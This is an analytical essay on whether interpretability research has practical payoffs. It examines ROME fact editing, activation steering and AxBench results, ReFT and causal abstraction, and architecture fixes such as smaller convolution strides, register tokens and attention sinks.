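In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where causal tracing finds it stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could already produce. For each fact, they traced its location, applied ROME at various layers and measured how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

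Edits at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, worked slightly worse for facts with a strong trace there (a correlation of −0.13). The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8%. ROME could also change many facts whose strongest traces were outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit.

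The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible gain at every layer tested except the last, so the figure must mostly reflect the failure at that layer. Edits worked almost equally well at the other layers, which left little variation for the trace to explain. However, the researchers got the same result when they scored edits on reworded prompts and similar subjects, and when they used another model, another dataset and another way of locating facts.

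They also tried to give tracing a better chance by changing the task. They erased facts, strengthened them, and even edited the model to answer correctly when its input contained the same noise that causal tracing uses. They did this with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of constrained fine-tuning. The trace never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. The result for erasing facts is especially surprising, because anyone who wants to remove something would expect to need its location. (In CLIP, switching off the attention heads that process text did work better than switching off random ones.)

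Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Since the layers' outputs add up, a strong enough change in one layer may override what the others contribute. Meng's team similarly conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable. The two groups therefore disagree less than the title of Hase's 2023 paper suggests, although ROME also worked at layers well outside the middle.

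The finding weakens the claim that the explanation led to ROME, though it doesn't make ROME a worse editor. Tracing did come first, and Hase and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works best on average. But they say Meng and colleagues chose MLP layers over attention layers partly because of trial edits, since both can show strong traces. Choosing which layer to edit doesn't require tracing the fact being edited. Meng and colleagues had also tried ROME at each combination of layer and token, and a search like that would have found a good setting without any tracing.

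ROME was also based on the idea of editing an MLP as a memory, which came from earlier work. In 2020 Bau and others inserted new key-value pairs into an image generator by solving the same kind of least-squares problem, and in 2021 Geva and others described MLP layers in transformers as key-value memories. The second of these is interpretability research, so ROME does build on the field, but on a general account of what MLP layers do, not on the method that located particular facts. Knowledge Neurons, another editor in Meng's comparison, did rely on locating each fact, by using gradients to find the neurons responsible. Its overall score was 35.6, barely above the unedited model and far below ordinary fine-tuning.

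People who use ROME now often skip causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, used the default layer in a standard software package, "eliminating the need for causal tracing". Such defaults can still depend on tracing indirectly. The default layer for GPT-J was chosen from averaged traces, though Hase's results suggest that many other layers would also have worked.

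### Editing under realistic conditions

By 2025, papers on fact editing routinely reported success rates of around 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) suspected that the usual tests were too easy. The tests supplied the correct earlier tokens as the edited model produced its answer, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut the output to the length of the right answer, which hid any errors after that point, and gave credit for partial matches.

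The team collected 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers. It then let each model answer freely until it stopped by itself, and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the success rates for ROME, MEMIT and FT-M, a version of fine-tuning.

| Model | Editor | Usual test | Free answer | Free answer, reworded question |
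|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% | 56.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.2% | 50.3% |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 84.5% | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 85.0% | 56.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.0% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
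| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% |

The paper's headline figure for free answers, 38.5%, is an average over six editors on Llama-2, and two newer editors lower it. ROME scored much higher than that, but it had lost most of the advantage over fine-tuning that made it stand out in 2022. It was clearly ahead only on Llama-3 with the original wording, and fine-tuning did at least as well on reworded questions in all three models. Yang and colleagues report that single edits did little damage to unrelated facts, so fine-tuning's old weakness of damaging other facts does not seem to have offset its gains. However, that check used unrelated questions, so it would miss changes to closely similar subjects.

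A deployed model would also need more than one correction. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, average success dropped to about 10%. *ALOE* (2026) reports the same problem in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: ROME and MEMIT lost nearly all their effect on CounterFact after a long stream of edits. AlphaEdit, a later editor from the same family, held up best among the established methods but damaged unrelated facts in Llama-3.1. Even the single-edit results may be overstated, since *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) found that editors that do well on conventional benchmarks do noticeably worse when a test covers more of the knowledge surrounding an edit.

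An engineer can also leave the weights alone and give the model the new fact as text, either in its standing instructions or through a retrieval system that looks up relevant passages for each question. Deleting the text undoes the change, and a database of 1,000 corrections does not degrade the model. However, retrieval makes prompts longer, and the search can miss the right passage. The old fact also stays in the weights, which matters if the purpose was to remove it. Neither Meng's comparison nor Yang's includes this baseline, so neither has a figure to compare with ROME's. Most engineers would nevertheless try this approach first, and a claim that fact editing is a practical payoff ought to include a comparison with it.

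ROME is a real tool, and its designers drew on their study of the model's internals to build it. But the evidence that it beats simpler methods comes mainly from a benchmark they wrote, and its lead shrank or disappeared when other researchers made the test more realistic.

### Steering with a vector

Steering leaves the weights unchanged. Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), is one of the simplest versions. It needs a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate":

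1. The user pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens.
2. The model processes each prompt, and the user records the activations at a chosen layer, h₊ for the first prompt and h₋ for the second.
3. The difference h₊ − h₋ is the steering vector.
4. When the model processes a new prompt, the user adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at that layer and lets the calculation continue:

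h ← h + c · (h₊ − h₋)

The number c sets the strength. The subtraction cancels most of what the two prompts have in common, and what remains should roughly represent how they differ. The method involves no training. The user has to choose the prompts, the layer and the strength, and can do so by trying several and reading the results.

A single pair of prompts can differ in accidental ways, so later versions average over many pairs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) computed its vectors from datasets of contrasting pairs and added them at every position after the user's prompt. It also compared steering with two methods familiar to engineers, system prompting and fine-tuning.

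Two other methods from 2023 relied more on what activations represent. *Inference-Time Intervention*, by Li and colleagues, aimed to make models such as LLaMA and Alpaca answer more truthfully. Using labelled examples, the researchers trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to tell true answers from false ones. They selected the heads where the probes worked best, found a direction in each head's activations associated with true answers, and shifted the activations along it while the model generated text. They sought to improve performance on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

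In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues applied the idea more widely, including to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They called their approach top-down and took inspiration from cognitive neuroscience, which often studies patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), contrasts this approach with attempts to break a network down into individual units. Under Greenblatt's narrow definition, then, one of the best-known steering methods is not mechanistic interpretability, and its proponents would agree.

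### Steering against asking

Early tests of steering covered few behaviours and seldom compared many methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark large enough to compare them properly. It tests how well each method works a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a model's answers to ordinary instructions. The main test used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, methods could use 144 short training examples, half of which contained the concept.

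A language model then rated every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores low. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

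AxBench also has a detection test, in which a method has to tell texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA (trained changes to weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
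| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector per concept) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it in front of the user's request. Prompting beat every other method, and its lead was larger in the bigger model, where it scored about 1.07, compared with about 0.71 in the smaller one. Difference in means, the averaged version of activation addition, scored about 0.24 in both. Linear artificial tomography, which AxBench took from Zou and colleagues, scored even lower, although Zou and colleagues had designed it for broad traits such as honesty, not for specific topics such as bridges.

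A linear probe detects concepts almost perfectly but is one of the worst ways to steer a model. The direction that best separates two kinds of text evidently differs from the one that best turns one kind into the other. Hase and colleagues had similarly found that knowing where a model stores a fact does not show how to change it. Detection also doesn't require access to the model, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

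AxBench favours prompting in some ways. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that its concepts come from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are often very fine-grained and follow no organised scheme. Many are topics or particular kinds of word. Prompting a model to mention apple trees is easy, since developers train these models to do what people ask. It is harder to prompt a model to stop believing misconceptions, because it may not know which of its beliefs are wrong. Wu and colleagues also admit that poor automatic labels may account for some of the sparse autoencoders' low score. These caveats don't change the result for tasks like mentioning apple trees, but they limit how far it applies to other kinds of behaviour.

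### Results since AxBench

Several teams have since improved steering, mostly through better training. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual training objective with one that compares pairs of answers. They trained the steering vector so that adding it should make the model prefer the answer that includes the concept, while removing its direction from the activations should make the model prefer the answer without the concept. In Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, this substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting but did not close it.

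Their most useful finding is that, when the aim was to suppress a concept, prompts designed to talk the model out of its instructions defeated the prompting baseline but not the trained interventions. This makes sense, since users can often persuade a model to ignore a written instruction but cannot simply tell it to ignore a change to its activations. A developer who needs a restriction to withstand hostile users may therefore have a reason to prefer steering, even though prompting gives better control with cooperative users.

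Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defended sparse autoencoders. They suspected that AxBench had used badly labelled features, so they matched features to the tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" was labelled "baseball". Steering with these features scored close to AxBench's reported result for LoRA. The two scores are not directly comparable, because LoRA was tested on AxBench's original concepts and might also have scored higher on the new, simpler labels, as prompting did. Prompting still scored higher than steering with the features. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to a model and think it more useful for checking labels than for production.

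Work published in 2026 confirms the general ranking on AxBench. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the evaluation and found that results varied more with steering vectors than with prompting, which it describes as a fundamental gap. This variation would matter to an engineer even if the averages were equal, because an unreliable control is hard to build on. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering to imitate prompting.

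The best evidence for a partial reversal comes from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026), which tested a new method in three models on four benchmarks. Fully tuned, the method beat every other activation method in all 12 combinations. Prompting still did better on AxBench, but the new method beat it in all three models on TruthfulQA and on tests of personality and emotion. This fits the idea that prompting works better for topics than for traits that are hard to put into words. This is a single, very recent study by the method's designers, and a developer who has labelled examples of truthful answers could also use them for fine-tuning. Still, it suggests that Li's team chose a promising target in 2023, and that AxBench's ranking does not settle which method is best for truthfulness.

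### Causal abstraction and Potts's claim

Potts credits improved steering to causal abstraction. In a typical test in that framework, researchers replace part of an activation for one input with the same part from another input, then check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Causal tracing overwrites activations in a similar way but doesn't test a specific algorithm.

The likeliest link to steering is representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, which also overwrites part of an activation. Wu, Yu and colleagues write its main version, LoReFT, as

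h ← h + α · (h · W₁ + b − h · W₂) · W₂ᵀ

where h is the activation vector, written as a row. The term h · W₂ reads the vector's current position along a few directions. LoReFT subtracts this and, with α set to 1, substitutes a new position, h · W₁ + b, leaving the rest of the vector alone. In a causal abstraction test the replacement would come from another input. Here training on examples determines it.

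On this reading, Potts is right that steering improved. In AxBench, which he co-wrote, LoReFT beat LoRA, and ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as difference in means. But AxBench classes LoReFT as fine-tuning, not steering, so LoReFT's score, the more impressive of the two, supports his claim only if steering is defined broadly. AxBench calls the overall results "sobering evidence of the current limitations of steering techniques", because ordinary prompting did better than both methods. Potts did not mention this in the list he published seven months later.

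Geiger, Potts and others published the causal abstraction framework in 2021 and extended it in 2022, but ReFT did not appear until 2024 and ReFT-r1 until 2025. The methods that made steering popular in 2023 used contrasting prompts, probes and averages, and did not depend on causal abstraction. At the end of 2023, a defender of the field could have cited working steering vectors and a theory of causal abstraction, but no evidence that the theory had improved steering.

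ReFT borrowed a form of intervention that researchers had used to test explanations, which is less than the word "theory" suggests. Its designers did not first work out what algorithm a model uses, and someone who applies LoReFT to a new model doesn't have to either.

### Access and explanation

Steering vectors do change a model's behaviour, but whether they count as a payoff of interpretability depends on how much a user has to know about the model. None of the steering methods described here requires identifying a circuit. To use activation addition, a user has to be able to read and write activations at one layer, and to believe that a simple direction can represent a concept. Interpretability researchers did a great deal to make that belief credible, though people had been finding meaningful directions in word vectors since at least 2013.

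Knowing which activations to steer can help. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) steers only selected activations in a model and measures the effect on commonsense and mathematics questions. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model answered 83.96% correctly with the paper's selection method and 79.08% with randomly chosen activations. Choosing the activations that differed most between contrasting examples, which takes only subtraction, gave 83.12%, over four-fifths of the improvement over random choice. Li's probes similarly find useful attention heads without showing what the heads compute.

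Casper had asked for edits guided by an explanation. ROME comes closer to this than steering does, because its designers derived the edit from a theory of what an MLP layer stores. But the edit needs only quite general parts of that theory, and tracing a particular fact adds almost nothing. Steering is a success for interpretability in Potts's broad sense, but it is weak evidence for reverse-engineering. It is also compatible with Segerie's view that simpler methods usually suffice, except perhaps for truthfulness and for restrictions that users try to defeat.

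A mechanistic account might still help predict side effects. In AxBench, stronger steering consistently made models worse at following instructions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that the benchmark looks for unintended effects only in instruction-following and fluency, and cites other studies in which steering made text less coherent, weakened a model's abilities or worked on some prompts and not others. Researchers now find such problems by steering the model and examining what it writes, but they might be able to foresee them if they understood what the later layers do with an added vector.

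## Design changes that came from inspecting activations

Researchers have several times changed a network's design to remove something odd they saw inside it. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus saw strange patterns in the early layers of an image classifier and altered its first layer, which noticeably reduced its mistakes. Ten years later, two groups found transformers using unimportant tokens in ways nobody had intended, and developers have since built versions of the groups' fixes into widely used models. These results are good evidence that inspecting a network's activations is useful, but weak evidence for reverse-engineering the network, since none of these researchers had to work out a circuit.

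### Faults in an image classifier

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest with a convolutional network. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture and records how strongly each position matches the filter. The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step. Krizhevsky's first layer had filters 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4. The contest ranked classifiers by top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct category was not among the classifier's five top-ranked categories.

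Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what each layer of this network responds to. The first layer was easy, because its filters apply directly to pixels and anyone can draw them as small pictures. For later layers they built a second network that runs the first one backwards:

1. They choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
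2. They undo the pooling, a step that keeps only the largest activation in each small region, by putting each value back where it came from.
3. They set negative values to zero, as the original network does.
4. They apply the layer's filters in reverse, which gives a pattern of activations for the layer below.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they reach the pixels.

The result shows which parts of the picture produced the activation. When those parts were covered with a grey square as a check, the activation dropped sharply.

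Zeiler and Fergus saw two faults in Krizhevsky's network. The first-layer filters picked up very fine and very broad patterns but few in between. The second-layer images showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a signal is sampled too coarsely, which they attributed to the long stride. They cut the filters to 7 pixels and the stride to 2, which gave cleaner images in both layers, and then tried several other changes.

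| Network | Top-5 error on validation pictures |
|---|---|
| Copy of Krizhevsky's network | 18.1% |
| New design, with smaller filters and a shorter stride | 16.5% |
| New design, final layers half as large | 17.6% |
| New design, final layers twice as large | 17.0% |
| New design, wider middle layers | 16.0% |
| New design, both parts enlarged | 16.9% |

The new design reduced the error by 1.6 points, but some of this may have come from a change unrelated to the visualisations. Krizhevsky had split his network across two graphics processors, which left out some connections between layers. Zeiler and Fergus added them, but did not test each change separately. They also noticed during training that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest, so they capped the size of every filter. They called this step crucial but did not report how much it helped.

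### The 2013 contest

Potts called the resulting classifier state of the art, which was true in a limited sense. In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus averaged six networks, reached an error of 14.8% on the test images and called it the best published result. They acknowledged in a footnote that entries in that year's contest had already done better. In the version they published in 2014, they dropped the claim and described their model as "some way short" of the contest winner.

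The winner was Clarifai, a company whose only listed team member was Zeiler. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lets readers compare his entry with its rivals. All the figures below are for entries that used no outside training data.

| Classifier | Top-5 error on test pictures |
|---|---|
| Krizhevsky's 2012 design, five networks | 16.4% |
| Zeiler and Fergus's published design, six networks | 14.8% |
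| Andrew Howard's contest entry | 13.6% |
| Zeiler and Fergus's contest entry, five networks | 13.5% |
| National University of Singapore | 13.0% |
| Clarifai, one network | 12.5% |
| Clarifai, several networks | 11.7% |

In his description of the Clarifai entry, Zeiler wrote that the visualisations made it "clearer what makes the model perform" and that he chose the architecture on that basis. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, also credits the visualisations, probably based on his description. If he was right, the gain was much larger than the 1.6 points in his paper with Fergus, since a single Clarifai network beat every rival's combination of networks.

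However, the description does not specify the architecture or what he saw that led him to it. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) compares Clarifai's single network with the best single network from the published study, and they differ by 3.6 points. Most of Clarifai's advantage therefore came from changes that nobody outside the company could examine. Zeiler knew best how he had found them, but he also had a new company to promote.

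Howard almost matched Zeiler and Fergus's contest entry without visualisation. He trained on more varied crops and colours and added networks that worked at higher resolutions. Zeiler and Fergus pointed out that an engineer could combine these methods with a better first layer, but Howard's result does show that there were other ways to gain a point or two in 2013.

### Would a search have found the shorter stride?

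An engineer can choose filter width and stride by trying different values. Each of Zeiler and Fergus's networks took about 12 days to train on one graphics processor, so testing four filter widths with three strides would have taken 144 days, or 12 days with a dozen processors. This was a lot of computing for two academics but not for a company. Zeiler and Fergus found the wider middle layers by this kind of trial and gained another half a point.

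Textbook signal processing theory also supported the change, because a stride of 4 can accurately record only patterns that repeat every 8 pixels or more. Someone who knew this could have predicted the aliasing without looking at the network, but only an experiment could show whether the aliasing mattered.

*OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013) also shortened the stride from 4 to 2, explaining only that a longer stride is faster but less accurate. Fergus was a co-author, so this was not an independent discovery. But any engineer could have given the same reason, so others would very likely have arrived at the shorter stride within a year or so.

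The visualisations probably saved Zeiler and Fergus some expensive experiments at a time when a few months mattered. The advantage was gone by 2014, when Google won the ImageNet competition with an error of 6.7% and an Oxford team came second with 7.3%. In their account, the organisers attribute the Oxford team's success to much deeper networks and Google's to a design that combined several scales. They do not mention visualisation in either case.

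People continued to inspect activations to improve network design. *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks* (2021), published by Facebook's AI researchers, describes visual tools for finding similar artefacts, which it traces to choices such as filter size and stride. When Segerie wrote in 2023 that he had never seen anybody use interpretability in industry, a reader who had worked at a computer-vision start-up replied that engineers there often visualised their networks and adjusted the settings by hand. This is one person's recollection, but such routine work would seldom appear in a research paper.

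### Register tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported a different kind of fault in vision transformers, which turn each patch of a picture into a token. A few tokens had activation vectors with far larger norms, or lengths, than the rest, and most of them came from plain background. The researchers concluded that the network had repurposed these patches for internal calculations. A patch of blue sky surrounded by more blue sky adds almost nothing, so the network can overwrite its vector with information about the whole picture and lose very little.

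This is a problem for anyone who uses the patch vectors to outline objects or estimate distances, because some of the vectors no longer describe their part of the picture. It doesn't matter much for labeling the picture as a whole.

Darcet and colleagues added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input. The network learns to use these as working space instead of the patches, and the user discards them at the end. The researchers reported that registers completely removed the artefacts, both in networks trained on labelled pictures and in those trained without labels. In the networks trained without labels, registers also set a new state of the art on tasks that require an answer for every pixel, and allowed existing object-discovery methods to work with larger models.

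Vision transformers may not all have this problem. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines it across architectures and counts a token as an outlier if its norm is in the top 2% for that model. Every model has such tokens, so finding them does not show that a model needs registers. The study therefore also checks whether the outliers behave differently from the other tokens.

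A search would have been more likely to find a shorter stride than to find registers. Engineers do not normally vary the number of blank tokens, although vision transformers already had one extra token, the class token. The search would also have needed the right test. Registers might have improved classification accuracy only slightly, since the network was already storing information about the whole picture somewhere. Someone testing object discovery could have noticed that larger models did worse than expected, but would still have had to work out why. Looking at the norms showed which patches were affected and suggested what the network lacked.

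Later researchers used model internals more precisely. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and edits their activations to imitate registers in an already trained model. This helps engineers who cannot afford to retrain a large model. It is also close to the kind of edit Casper asked for, one guided by an explanation of the model, though it requires finding a few neurons rather than a whole algorithm.

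### Attention sinks

In the same month as the register study, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described a similar oddity in language models. Many attention heads put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens of the text, whatever those tokens were. Xiao's team called these tokens attention sinks. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* treats both the sinks and the background patches as examples of transformers' tendency to create tokens with very large norms during processing.

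The likely cause is softmax, which converts a head's matching scores into shares of attention that always add up to 1. When nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are a convenient place because every later token can attend to them.

Attention heads put their surplus attention on the first few tokens, which caused a problem when engineers tried to keep a model running through a very long conversation. To save memory, they stored the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, and the model's output degraded sharply as soon as the first tokens dropped out. Xiao's team kept the first few tokens along with the recent ones, and the model could then generate text stably for millions of tokens without further training. The fix does not lengthen the model's memory, since it still loses everything between the first tokens and the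 recent ones.

An engineer could easily have found this remedy by trial and error. The output visibly failed when the text first exceeded the storage limit, so an engineer would suspect the tokens that had just been dropped. Testing whether to keep them takes a few lines of code and no training. Looking at the attention explained why such uninformative tokens mattered, but the fix did not require that explanation.

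The explanation was more useful for designing new models. If heads need somewhere to put surplus attention, a designer can provide it by adding a term with a learned number b to the bottom of the softmax formula:

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_k))

Here s_j is the head's matching score for token j, and a_j is that token's share of attention. Suppose a head gives each of 1,000 tokens a score of 0. Under the usual formula, the tokens share 100% of its attention. With b at about 9.1, they share only 10%, so the head adds correspondingly little to the model's calculation. OpenAI built learned sinks of this kind into gpt-oss, the openly available language models it released in August 2025. That month, Meta released DINOv3, a family of vision models with register tokens.

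Gated attention solves the same problem by multiplying a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, so a head with nothing to contribute can set its output close to zero. Alibaba used this in its Qwen3-Next models in September 2025. Its researchers had compared many gates and found that the best ones also largely eliminated attention sinks. They arrived at the design mainly through this search, and the study of sinks helped them explain why it worked.

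Learned sinks also had another possible origin. In July 2023, two months before Xiao's study, the programmer Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator so that an attention head could attend to nothing. He reasoned from the formula and from reports of unusually large activations that made models hard to compress. His proposal drew partly on inspections of activations but did not require knowing about attention sinks.

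### The logit lens and faster inference

It is harder to tell where a design came from when its authors do not mention interpretability at all. Segerie's example was the logit lens, which reads a provisional prediction from a middle layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(N(h_ℓ) · U)

Here h_ℓ is the activation vector after layer ℓ, N is the model's usual rescaling step, and U converts activations into logits. The same calculation can also save time, because a model that is already confident halfway through can output the token and skip the remaining layers. If half of all tokens finished at the halfway point, the model would save a quarter of its work on the layers, minus the computation for the extra predictions.

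Segerie mentioned the paper on faster inference as a warning that interpretability speeds up AI development. This assumes that the paper's idea came from interpretability. The paper did not cite the logit lens, which is slight evidence against that assumption, and the history of the idea is better evidence. By 2016, four years before anyone described the logit lens, engineers were attaching classifiers to the middle layers of image networks so that the networks could stop early on easy images. The logit lens may have shown that a language model's middle layers produce usable predictions without extra training, but researchers working on speed had good reason to test that themselves.

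The example is therefore poor evidence for either side, because counting the faster model as a success for interpretability requires the same unproven assumption as counting it as a harm.

### What counts as interpretability

Almost all of this work counts as interpretability research under Potts's broad definition. He credits the study of outlier activations and attention sinks with "numerous fundamental improvements". He thinks sceptics who exclude the step from analysis to improvement define the field too narrowly.

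He has a good case for the image classifier, registers and attention sinks. In each, people explained a fault by examining what was happening inside a network, without having to identify an algorithm.

But Potts also says that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. If all such analysis counts as interpretability, then so does any engineer's thinking about why a model failed, and the claim that interpretability improves models can hardly be false. Interpretability would then include the work of the researchers who found the weakness of state-space models by sorting their wrong predictions, without looking at activations.

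He does not apply the broad definition consistently either. He says that free-form analysis revealed why GPT-4o had become so flattering, but cites this as a case where interpretability did not help. He could reply that OpenAI's analysis looked at training and outputs, while the study of attention sinks looked at activations. That distinction is sensible but requires a narrower definition than the one he uses to claim credit for engineering.

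Casper mainly criticized circuit-style research in the AI safety community, and these examples do little to weaken that criticism. Zeiler and Fergus worked long before that community took up interpretability, and mainstream machine-learning researchers produced the studies of registers and attention sinks seven months after he wrote. The examples are stronger evidence against his wider doubts about the rest of interpretability research, though he had allowed for exceptions.

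They also fit his view that researchers should use an easy method if it does the job. Plotting the norms of some tokens or drawing a layer's filters takes far less work than decoding a circuit, and in 2013 drawing filters also took less computing than training a dozen networks to compare their strides.
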